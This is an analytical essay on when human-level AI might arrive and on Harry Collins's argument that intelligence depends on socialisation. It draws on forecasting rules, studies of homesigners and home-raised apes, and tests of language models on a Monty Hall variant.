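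Each row of the table also rests on very little evidence, a single date. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) is generally hostile to precise probabilities drawn from so little data. Because the observation period begins with an advance, it was bound to contain one, so the advance shows only that the rate isn't zero. Sevilla and Erdil get a usable answer by adding an imaginary "virtual success". They warn that this makes the rule too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. The period here is only nine years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly complains that the older rule from which theirs descends typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

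The estimate can use the dates of several past advances, but it then depends on which ones are counted. For S advances in the T years since the first of them, Sevilla and Erdil's formula becomes (1 + t/T)^(−S). If deep learning and the transformer count as advances of equal size, then S = 2, T = 16 and the median wait falls to 6.6 years, with a 25% chance of success within 2.5 years. Adding the multi-layer perceptron, from a 1967 paper, makes S = 3 and T = 59, which more than doubles the median to 15.3 years.

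One could also apply the rule to human-level AI. Researchers have sought it for about 70 years without success, which gives a median wait of another 70 years and a 7% chance of success in the next five. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a more careful version, which treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success and lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first trial. Alexander could object that a year in the 1960s, with few researchers and weak computers, should hardly count as a trial. If so, the nine-year figure would also need adjusting for effort.

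The next big advance may not be the one human-level AI needs. Suppose each transformer-sized advance has a one-in-three chance of being the right one. The rate of useful advances is then λ/3, and the chance of waiting more than *t* years becomes a/(a + t/3). The median wait rises from 9 years to 27, and the 25th percentile from 3 years to 9.

Human-level AI may need more than one advance. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least *k* advances within *t* years is (t/(a + t))^k. For two transformer-sized advances, that gives a 25% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within about 22. Researchers see gaps in current models, from continual learning to physical understanding, so the need for several advances is hard to dismiss, though a single idea might close several of these gaps.

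The missing idea may already be in a paper but untried at scale, which would shorten the wait. Few people in 2017 could have known that the transformer would come to count as a breakthrough.

### More researchers and computing power already built

Alexander expects the objection that the easy ideas have already been found. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, and AI is beginning to contribute to the research. He therefore treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait.

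The history of computer chips fits the first half of this reply. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Ideas became harder to find, and industry paid for more people to look for them. The paper adds that an 18-fold increase in artificial researchers could take little more than a year at current growth rates, without extra cost. That would be a large advantage if the artificial researchers were as good as human ones and didn't all pursue the same ideas. Experiments would still limit how much time they saved.

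But extra researchers shorten the wait only if they work on the missing idea, and another part of Alexander's argument suggests that they won't. He thinks the leading companies have no reason to risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. In the meantime, much of the growth in research goes into refining methods that the sceptics think lack something. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try out existing proposals. That estimate is optimistic, since 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from deep learning on his own list.

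He would probably blame that gap largely on slow computers. In his other reply, he argues that ChatGPT, the transformer's first great commercial success, came five years after the transformer, and that most of that time went on scaling up. Companies have now built the computing power, so a new paradigm invented in 2030 could have enough almost at once to train a model the size of a human brain. This argument is persuasive for any idea that runs well on existing chips, but weaker for some of the possible paradigm shifts in *From AGI to ASI*, such as analogue computing, which would need new machines. More computing power would also do little to speed up an idea that needs years of contact with people.

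### What the wait does to a forecast

An example with invented figures shows how much the dispute matters. Suppose that human-level AI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years if current methods are enough, and a 30% chance if it needs a breakthrough. Write q for the probability that it needs one:

P(human-level AI within five years) = (1 − q) × 0.6 + q × 0.3

A forecaster with q = 0.6 gets 0.24 + 0.18, or 42%. If a good argument persuades the forecaster to raise q to 0.8, the forecast falls six percentage points, to 0.12 + 0.24, or 36%. Even complete certainty that AI needs a breakthrough would leave the forecast at 30%.

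The result depends mainly on the 30% figure. The waiting-time rule gives a 36% chance of a transformer-sized advance within five years and 24% for one the size of deep learning. Alexander's argument therefore supports roughly 30%, but only if the first big advance is the right one, is sufficient, and goes into use immediately. The transformer-sized figure drops from 36% to 25% if two years pass between the idea and the finished system, to 16% if only a third of advances are of the right kind, and to 13% if AI needs two advances.

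| Chance within five years if AI needs a breakthrough | Forecast when q = 0.6 | Forecast when q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 36% |
| 15% | 33% | 24% |
| 5% | 27% | 16% |

In the bottom row, the same change in q lowers the forecast by 11 points, or two fifths. So Alexander is right that needing a breakthrough does not imply that AI is far away, but his opponents can still be right that AI is far away.

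A forecaster who changes q sometimes has to change the other figures too. If they come to think that models need a better memory, they can reasonably keep the 30%. But if Dreyfus convinces them that a machine needs a childhood, they should lower both q and the 30%, because that implies the missing piece is large.

### Growth that does not wait for breakthroughs

*From AGI to ASI* bases its forecast on three growth rates instead of the gaps between ideas. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over the last decade, spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Together, these rates multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to ten because each rate is uncertain. Five years of tenfold growth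 would make effective compute 100,000 times larger. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still make it about 1,800 times larger over the same five years.

The factor of three includes the effect of new ideas. The paper's example is AlexNet, a network that set a new standard in image recognition in 2012. Each year since, researchers have needed about a third as much computing as the year before to match it. The paper attributes such gains largely to many small changes, and much less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If that is right, this part of progress can continue for years, and forecasting it doesn't require predicting when the next breakthrough will come.

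However, the measure only tracks the cost of reaching a standard that somebody has already reached. Even a hundred years of falling costs would not show whether some further ability needed a breakthrough.

*From AGI to ASI* is more cautious than Alexander about predicting new paradigms. It calls true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict and says that forecasters can fit models to past data only for the scaling route. It does expect shifts to come when refinements of the current paradigm reach their ceiling, which is close to Alexander's view of when companies will start looking. It gives no median or 25% point. That restraint seems justified, given how much one extra date changes the waiting-time rule's estimate, but a forecaster who has to give a number still needs a starting point.

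The recent record of forecasts is mainly relevant to the other case, in which current methods are enough. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the speed of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

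Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize-level problem by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came about 28 years before that date.

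He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one, but the new trend held. He also misread benchmark scores. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can become high ones quickly.

Todd and most others were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a different survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. That survey's forecasts were mostly close, but the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. So "almost everyone" is too strong for forecasting in general, though the large errors that Todd and Epoch found were nearly all in the same direction.

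These results are a good reason to raise the 60% in the two-case forecast, and perhaps to lower q. They have much less bearing on the 30%, because Todd's forecasters went wrong in extending visible trends, and there is no trend to extend for an idea that nobody has had. The closest thing to a test is the arrival of long reasoning in 2024, which changed what models could do within about a year. If the missing idea is that size, the top row of the first table applies and the wait may be hard to notice.

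### If the missing idea is about society

Alexander's timescale is based on the gaps between ideas about algorithms. If Collins is right that AI builders must first understand how people become members of a society, a different timescale may apply. Turing raised the social side of intelligence in 1948, and in the 78 years since then nobody has produced an account of socialisation precise enough to build from. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for an event that has never happened puts the chance of no success in the next *t* years at a/(a + t), where *a* is the length of the search so far. The chance of success is therefore 6% in the next five years, and reaches 25% only after 26 years.

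With 6% in place of 30%, the forecast for q = 0.6 falls from 42% to about 28%. On these invented figures, deciding that the missing piece is social lowers the forecast by 14 points, more than twice as much as raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 does. Collins's claim that the obstacle is social therefore matters more for dating human-level AI than the claim that a breakthrough is needed.

The 78 years probably overstate the difficulty. Very few engineers tried to build machines that could join a society during that time, and for most of it no machine could hold a conversation. If we count from the first fluent language models, only a few years have passed.

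Slow experiments are a better reason to expect a longer wait. Researchers can often test a new idea about algorithms on a small model overnight, but to test an idea about how newcomers absorb a community's judgement, they have to wait while the newcomers absorb it. *From AGI to ASI* lists economies and societies among the systems that researchers must study in real time whenever simulations are not precise enough. Simulated societies run faster, but researchers have to check them against real ones. Existing computing power, which is the basis of Alexander's second reply, would therefore help less here than with an algorithm.

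All this assumes that understanding has to come before building, and language models are already a partial counterexample. If engineers can again succeed without a theory, the remaining delay is the time a machine must spend among people. Running many copies would shorten some of that time, since a million copies can hold a million conversations in a day and pool what they learn. But a machine that joins a team also learns from how the same few people respond over months, as they come to trust its work or find mistakes it made much earlier, and running more copies would not speed that up.

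## Why a copied brain might lack human intelligence

According to Collins, an exact, neuron-by-neuron copy of a newborn's brain running on a computer would capture very little of human intelligence. He told Richards that two drawings in his book sum up the reason.

The first shows the brain of a cartoon figure called Sam, arranged the way the inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks brains work. In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil calls hierarchical thinking the special aptitude of the mammalian brain, and he models it as a stack of pattern recognisers. The lowest ones respond to simple features such as edges, and those above respond to combinations of features, up to whole objects and ideas. Signals also travel down the stack. Someone who has read the letters A, P, P and L expects an E, and will read even a smudge as one. Specialists have told Collins that this model is far too simple, but he accepts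 it for the sake of argument.

The second drawing adds a layer at the top, made of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone Sam associates with. In Collins's example, Sam's lower layers can pick out a long, flat piece of wood with a handle, but Sam can recognise it as a cricket bat only after living among people who have cricket bats. In a society without cricket, the top layer contains nothing that matches the object, and Sam rejects the identification.

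The drawing can't be literally right, because no nerve runs from one person's head to another's. Other people affect Sam through sight, sound and touch, and whatever Sam learns from them ends up in Sam's own brain. A cricketer marooned alone on an island would still recognise bats decades later. So a brain may need other people to acquire its concepts but not to keep them. Collins can reply that words and customs change, so the cricketer would come home to unfamiliar rules and slang. But an exact copy of an adult cricketer's brain would start with everything the cricketer knew and only gradually go out of date. Collins's argument has much more force against a copy of a newborn's brain.

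### Groups within groups

Collins's "fractal model" describes society as groups within groups, which he compares to a cauliflower whose florets consist of smaller florets. For example, scientists include physicists, and physicists include the specialists who look for gravitational waves. At the top level are abilities that nearly everyone in the society shares, such as speaking the native language, following its moral code and knowing what counts as dirty. Newcomers join a group at any level by spending time with its members until they talk and judge as the members do.

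People who wear shoelaces don't count as a group in this sense because they share no special understanding. An outsider could pass for one of them just by lying, but would find it much harder to pass for a gravitational-wave physicist.

Collins divides socialisation into three stages, with boundaries he admits are somewhat arbitrary. Primary socialisation happens in the family, where a child learns to speak and picks up basic moral ideas. Secondary socialisation happens at school, where the child learns written language and some technical concepts, and begins to join some specialised groups and not others. Tertiary socialisation happens in universities, apprenticeships and specialised jobs. By the end, a person is a particular combination of groups, as a molecule is a combination of atoms. Collins also compares a person to a thermometer in a liquid, because a person's fluency depends on the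 surrounding society as the reading depends on the liquid. But the reading also depends on the thermometer being the right kind of object, since a wooden stick in the same liquid would give no reading.

He gives small, trusting groups a special role. He speculates that babies first learn that the world is stable, and that statements can be true, because their parents always call each object by the same name. If the parents called a rattle a dummy one day and a dog the next, the child would never learn to name anything. He thinks research teams at the frontier of science work similarly. They meet face to face, choose their members carefully, and agree among themselves on what they are seeing. His speculation is plausible for the extreme case, where names keep changing, but children can clearly cope with some inconsistency. In many bilingual homes, each parent has a different word for the dog,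 and the child learns both.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins called tacit knowledge the crucial part of expertise. It includes knowing which published work to take seriously and which to ignore. He thinks people can get it only by belonging to the community of experts, so he doubts that distance learning can replace group membership.

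His best-known example comes from the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. For example, the laser failed if one electrical lead was too long, because the extra length slowed the surge of current. Some builders had short leads only because they had copied a layout that happened to have them. They didn't know that the length mattered, so they could not have put it in a paper, but a visitor could still pick up the right design from them without either side noticing.

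In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge by why it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or have not noticed it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. A cyclist can balance without being able to say how, though engineers can write down the physics and build a machine that does it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and his example is riding a bicycle in traffic. The cyclist has to judge who will give way and what a driver's glance means, and the answers vary between cities and change over time.

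On this account, only collective knowledge is a lasting obstacle for machines. The knowledge missing in the laser case was relational, and anyone could write it down once physicists understood why the lead mattered. The laser case therefore supports his view of AI less than its fame suggests.

Collective knowledge is easiest to see in actions that have no fixed form, which Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch called "polimorphic" actions in 1998. Greeting a colleague is one example. "Good morning, how was your weekend?" is friendly at nine o'clock on Monday, but repeating it to the same person an hour later would be strange, so a second friendly greeting has to be different. Dialling a telephone number, by contrast, works every time when repeated exactly, and engineers automated it long ago.

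Following a rule can also involve knowing when to break it. Other drivers would not object to someone crossing a solid white line to get round a fallen tree. Programmers could add fallen trees to a list of exceptions, but new cases would keep turning up, as with the trophy sentences.

### Passing as a physicist

Most people who know a field's language learned it while doing the work. Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for fluency that someone gets purely from being immersed in a field's conversation, without being able to do the work. He thinks it explains how specialists who can't do one another's jobs work together, and how good managers direct work they have never done.

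Collins tests for it with the Imitation Game, which resembles a Turing test except that both hidden players are people. A judge who belongs to a group questions a real member and an outsider pretending to be one, then tries to tell them apart by their answers. Baum recounts that when Collins played the outsider, gravitational-wave physicists could not distinguish him from one of their own. Collins has passed twice, but he says he "wouldn't have a hope" of passing as an expert on the AI he criticises.

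Games that Collins and his colleagues reported in 2006 give broader evidence. Colour-blind players, who had spent their lives among people who talk about colour, could pass as people with normal colour vision, but players with normal vision, who had rarely heard colour-blind people discuss what they see, could not pass as colour-blind. Conversation had evidently taught the colour-blind players to talk convincingly about an experience they had never had.

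These results support the claim that immersion in talk can be enough for fluency, but they are weaker evidence that it is necessary. Testing that would require comparing Collins with someone who had spent as many years reading the physicists' papers and emails without ever meeting them. Answering questions about a gravitational-wave detector also differs from building one, although much intellectual work, such as reviewing a proposal or planning a project, consists mainly of informed talk.

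### The newborn's brain on its own

Suppose the copied newborn has a simulated body and a landscape to explore, but no company. It could still tell a rock from a tree. In lecture slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, Collins accepts that evolution has given animals a basic ability to recognise objects that doesn't depend on culture. He was responding to a founder of deep learning, who had told him that an algorithm could sort unlabelled handwritten digits into the right clusters by similarity alone. So the copy might even sort digits into ten heaps, but it could not discover that 7 belongs with 3 and Ω does not, because only custom makes some marks numerals.

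The copy could learn that dropped things fall and that fire burns, and it might invent a few tools. It would have no native language and no number words, and it could not know what a promise or a debt is, since both exist only between people.

In his own, more generous thought experiment, Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet, but has never had a family. He argues that this child would form no stable view of the world, because the internet contains every possible opinion and nobody has shown the child which ones to trust. He uses the example against people who blame language models' errors on a lack of consciousness, since the child is conscious and he thinks it would do no better.

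Collins doesn't give that conclusion enough support. A bright reader might notice which sources agree with one another, correct their mistakes and predict what happens next. Collins has to assume that the child could not get far this way, which is what a critic would dispute.

### Children without language or company

It would be unethical to raise a child alone as an experiment, but some neglected children have grown up in similar conditions. Dumas (2022), in *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, describes orphanages in eastern Europe that isolated children except for brief human contact at feeding times. Many died. Survivors who were adopted often had smaller brains, delayed language, cognitive impairments and severe anxiety, and most who reached adulthood had lasting problems.

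The orphans' cases show that a human brain left largely alone does not develop normally. They are much weaker evidence on whether knowledge comes from society, because the orphans lacked affection and touch as well as culture. Dumas also recounts experiments on rat pups, which grew poorly without their mothers even when they had enough food. A researcher restored their growth by giving them ten firm strokes on the back of the neck with a camera brush every five minutes. Rats have no language or customs, so a lack of touch may also explain part of what happened in the orphanages.

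Homesigners provide a cleaner comparison. They are deaf people who grow up in hearing families who talk and live with them but know no sign language, and they invent their own gestures. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35, who were sociable and had little or no schooling. For comparison, they tested six deaf adults who had helped create a shared sign language at school, and up to eight hearing Spanish speakers with almost no schooling.

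In one task, a participant saw a cat on one side of a card while the experimenter saw a cap on the other. Every participant could say what the experimenter saw. The homesigners also did as well as the others at working out how an object looked from another angle and at remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed.

The four homesigners failed tests of false belief, which require predicting what someone who is mistaken about the facts will think or do. Typically developing children usually master these tests within a few years of learning to talk. Both comparison groups did better than the homesigners, though some of their members also failed. One of these groups was unschooled Spanish speakers, so lack of schooling is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Four people is a very small sample, but about thirty years of watching others had not been enough for them to pass.

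Studies of number skills give a similar result. *The counting principle makes number words unique* discusses Nicaraguan homesigners who handle money and live among people who count, but never learned to recite a list of numbers. People without such a list tend to treat larger numbers as approximate. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf children who get their first language late struggle even with quantities of one to three. This is surprising because deaf adults with almost no language have done well with such small sets.

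The homesigners had company, family life and some part in the local economy, so isolation does not easily explain their difficulties. But they lacked a language that other people fully shared. Their case therefore supports Collins's emphasis on language more than a general claim that intelligence comes from taking part in society.

### Apes raised as children

No ape raised in a human home has become nearly as human as we would expect if society supplied human intelligence. In the early twentieth century, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her with their ten-month-old son Donald. Dumas reports that they bathed, dressed, fed and talked to both in the same way. Gua was ahead in walking and sitting, and she learned the meaning of about as many words as Donald, two months sooner. The Kelloggs stopped the experiment early because Donald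 had begun to copy her, for example by barking at food. Kellogg concluded that Gua had acted much as a child would, except where "the structure of her body and brain" prevented it.

No home-raised chimpanzee has learned to speak. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* attributes this partly to anatomy, so sign language is a fairer test. Tatu, a chimpanzee, joined a project in Nevada at three days old and grew up with carers who used only American Sign Language around her. According to *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary*, she had about 135 signs at age five and 215 at 43. A human five-year-old knows several thousand words and can combine them into sentences nobody has said before.

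Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, reviewed experiments in which apes raised or trained by humans copied actions better than other apes. In one, they copied familiar actions such as spinning an object, though children of two and a half were almost twice as accurate. The apes remained poor at copying new actions and actions they could not see themselves perform, such as facial expressions. Since some of them had been taught to imitate, Subiaul doubts that a lack of experience explains the gap.

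Apes' limits may still be higher than people thought. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) found that Kanzi, who communicated with printed symbols, could keep track of imaginary juice that an experimenter "poured" between empty containers. But the experiments tested whether he could follow a human's game and did not show him inventing one. Paul Harris, a Harvard psychologist, told Live Science (*Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*) that it would be "a big leap" to compare this with the pretend play of two-year-olds.

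### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested which abilities separate people from apes before schooling has much effect. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a puzzle after watching a demonstration.

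| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using human cues to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Herrmann and colleagues think humans have evolved special skills for absorbing a culture, and that these skills make the rest of human thinking possible. If people had simply evolved more general intelligence, they reasoned, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. So they agree with Collins about where people get most of their knowledge, but they locate the ability to get it in the individual.

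The results have other explanations. The children beat the apes on physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might be specially good at understanding unseen causes, of which other people's thoughts are one example. The children had also been talking for about a year and had already had a good deal of socialisation, so the study cannot show how much of their advantage was inborn.

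Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, consider such comparisons between apes and children worthless as evidence about evolution. The apes were aged from three to 21, lived in sanctuaries and had much less experience than the children of human conventions such as pointing. Only the apes sat in cages during the tests, though both groups faced the experimenter through a clear window. Upbringing affects scores. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* cites evidence that infant chimpanzees with richer nursery care developed better social skills than those with standard care.

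The cages alone cannot explain why chimpanzees matched children on physical tasks but fell so far behind on social ones. Unfamiliar human customs could explain more of the gap, because they matter mainly in the social tasks. The tests also barely separate monkeys from apes, so they may be too coarse to show that chimpanzees and toddlers understand the physical world equally well. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes.

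Even so, Leavens and colleagues accept that speech is "a true species difference". They note that every ape brought up in close contact with people has learned to point, but none has learned to talk. The case against Collins therefore doesn't depend on Herrmann's numbers. Gua and Tatu were raised in human society and did not become fluent, so something about the individual must matter a great deal.

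Collins accepts this. He thinks Washoe and Nim, two other chimpanzees who were trained in sign language, failed mainly because they had the wrong kind of brain and the wrong anatomy for speech, and he notes that cats and dogs live in human homes without becoming human. His term "socialness" means the *capacity* to become socially fluent, which belongs to an individual. But this weakens the claim that the problem is not in the brain. A neglected orphan was held back by a lack of society, whereas Gua was limited by her brain. Whether engineers need to build a better learner or give it a better upbringing depends on which of these cases their machines resemble. In either case, making a machine that others can socialise is largely a matter of designing its internal workings.

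### Children who made their own language

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another, and most were homesigners. A school in Managua brought many of them together. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that the school had 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and 251 in 1983. By 1983, the city's schools for deaf children and adolescents had more than 400 pupils in total, according to *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages*.

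The teachers were trying to teach the children to lip-read Spanish. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes how the children signed to each other on the school bus and in the playground, and gradually settled on the same signs and ways of making them. This became Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger children then changed the language as they learned it. *From Seed to System* examines the facial expressions that accompany questions such as "who" and "where". The first group of signers sometimes furrowed their brows, but this became the main way to mark such questions only among the second group, who had learned the language from the first.

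The thermometer comparison leaves out what these children did, which was to create a sign language when there was none around them to absorb. They had their home gestures, the gestures of hearing people and a working society to talk about, but they made the language themselves, so its structure must have come partly from the way human children learn. But nobody had created such a language alone. Thirty-year-old homesigners still had only their own gesture systems, while the schoolchildren had a shared language within a few years.

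A single copy of a newborn's brain, run alone, would probably never develop a full language. A few hundred copies that grew up together might develop one within a generation or two, if they could see each other and had something to talk about. The engineers copying the brains might not need a theory of socialisation, since parents and the schoolchildren managed without one.

### Whether the machine needs a body

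Nicaraguan Sign Language uses hands and faces, which raises the question of how much of a body a machine would need. Dreyfus answered in the title of a 1967 article, "Why computers must have bodies in order to be intelligent". He drew heavily on the philosopher Samuel Todes, who analysed how people know the world by moving around in it. Collins points out in the Cardiff slides that Todes deliberately left our experience of other people out of his analysis.

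Collins agrees with Dreyfus about societies but disagrees about individuals. A community of creatures without knees would be unlikely to develop chairs, or the many expressions that depend on sitting down. Human-like societies therefore need members with human-like bodies. But once the language exists, a newcomer can learn it without having such a body.

His main example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had never fed herself or used the toilet without help, yet she spoke eloquently and was unusually intelligent and well read. Her case is good evidence that people can become fluent without doing most of what they talk about, but weaker evidence that a body is unnecessary, because she could hear, speak and feel, and other people looked after her every day. She also had a human brain, which evolution had shaped in creatures that walked and handled things.

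Collins still allows that individual machines may need bodies. Baum notes that Collins considers in his book whether robots would need some equivalent of eating, because people bond over meals. Collins also stresses meeting face to face. Baum therefore expects him to disagree with most of the surveyed AGI experts, who thought text or voice would probably be enough. Baum suspects the experts are right, but calls the question hard to settle.

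The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If a single machine can learn a culture through language, as Collins argues from Madeleine's case, then a voice connection might be enough, as long as people on the other end treat the machine as someone worth talking to. The remaining problem is how to build a machine that can learn this way. Collins wrote in the same slides that "we do not know how to build a socialisable machine", but he conceded that his criticism of AI, which had held up well for a couple of decades, might be "becoming less secure".

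## What a model learns from text and what it misses

Language models are the closest thing so far to a socialisable machine, and by 2024 Collins had changed his argument to account for them. His old complaint about hand-written rules no longer applied, because a neural network finds rules in what people have written and can pick up new ones as usage changes. Collins calls this "implicit supervision" because people created the order that the network finds, even though nobody marks its answers. He tried it on his own word processor by typing a few sentences about the mountains of an invented country, typlop grubston. When he began to type the name again, the software suggested the rest.

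Large language models do something similar on a vast scale. In training, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. The software then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss:

L = −Σ log p(next word | the words before it)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the words that followed. Suppose 60% of writers finish a sentence with one opinion and 40% with the opposite. If the model gives the first ending a probability of p, its average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = 0.6. So the model learns how common each opinion is, but not which one to believe. Grammar is easier to learn because nearly everyone who writes English writes it fluently.

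Collins's revised objection rests on this difference between fluency and substance. A model's education starts without the early years in a family. It begins with written language, at a stage most of the way through a child's school years, and takes in every opinion on the internet at once. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. The list looked entirely convincing, but one book had the wrong title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two had altered versions of other authors' titles.

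Collins underrates how much a model can learn from context. A passage that opens like a physics journal makes physicists' claims more probable, while an opening typical of a conspiracy website favors different claims. A model can therefore learn which kinds of people say what, but it still has to learn whom to trust. Developers later teach it some of that by having people rate its answers. Collins compares these raters to surrogate parents who provide late what a child gets early from family. He also sees the ratings as a return to the old practice of putting rules in by hand. That is only partly right, because the ratings adjust the same parameters as the text did and affect answers that no rater saw.

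His conclusion was still more hopeful than his earlier work. He thought a machine with a human-like moral sense would have to grow up in a family, as researchers had tried with chimpanzees. It would need to understand speech and recognise objects, and he no longer considered those abilities out of reach.

### Eight reasons for ignoring a paper

Two years later, Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, looked at how trained scientists decide what to read. They drew on a 2014 study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard kind of detector, which sends laser beams through tubes emptied of air. A physics professor had written the paper, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to follow it up.

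Collins compiled eight reasons. The first comes from his own understanding of how science works, and the physicists reported the other seven. The right-hand column below adds the nearest thing a model could find in writing.

| Why the physicists ignored the paper | Nearest written substitute |
|---|---|
| Their training had directed their attention elsewhere | Which papers specialists cite |
| Unspoken features of its style | The style of many accepted and rejected papers |
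| They had never heard of the journal | The journal's citation record |
| They had never heard of the author | The author's citation record |
| They had never come across this article or a similar one by the author | Searches of the literature |
| The author had achieved little in science | The author's list of publications |
| The same few people wrote for the journal and cited one another | The network of citations |
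| It was a typical "cranky" attack on relativity, long out of date | Earlier attacks and the replies to them |

Collins and Thorne admit that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but they doubt that physicists would accept a statistical substitute, for two reasons. First, nobody can say where the limits should lie, and a strict rule against self-citation would exclude Collins, who often cites himself. Second, new ideas are rare in the written record at first, so a filter based on that record would reject all of them. The physicists knew of this danger, and one mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". They had considered Joe Weber's claim that his type of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone believed.

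Three of the eight reasons also depend on what the reader has not come across. A specialist who has never heard of a journal after twenty years in the field can infer that it is probably fringe. A model is trained on fringe journals along with everything else, so it can't use unfamiliarity as evidence in this way.

Collins and Thorne trace these judgements to speech. They argue that a new idea starts in talk within small, closed groups, and they count emails between people who have already met as talk. Most ideas go no further. The rest gradually move into preprints, journals and textbooks, where models can read them. The claim is convincing for matters that nobody has yet thought to write down, such as the short lead in the laser. It is less secure for the fringe paper, because the survey recorded the physicists' reasons but not where they learned to reason that way. Readers have to rely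 on Collins's decades of fieldwork for that.

### The goat and the car

Collins and Thorne then tried to show what happens when a question has no written history. They used the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door B. The first choice is right one time in three, and opening C does not change that, so B hides the car two times in three.

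In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or because somebody had corrected the model by hand.

So in April 2025 they invented a new version. The few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the game, the contestant picks box A, and the host shows a goat in box C. The contestant must then decide whether to switch to B. All 20 systems on their panel advised switching. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might have changed what the prizes were worth. This occurred to all ten people whose answers counted. A goat gives milk and meat, and a car is not much use without petrol. Someone who wants a goat should stay with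 A, which has a two-in-three chance of hiding one, or ask for C, as one person suggested, because the host has already shown a goat there.

The researchers had received 14 human replies and dropped four. Two gave an answer with no explanation, and two people got caught up in disputing the original solution. Counting those four as failures would make the result ten out of 14 against none out of 20, which is still far from chance. If ten of the 34 respondents had raised the point at random, all ten would have been people only about once in 131,000 tries:

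C(14,10) / C(34,10) = 1,001 / 131,128,140

That figure exaggerates the evidence, though, because the 20 systems were not independent. Six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

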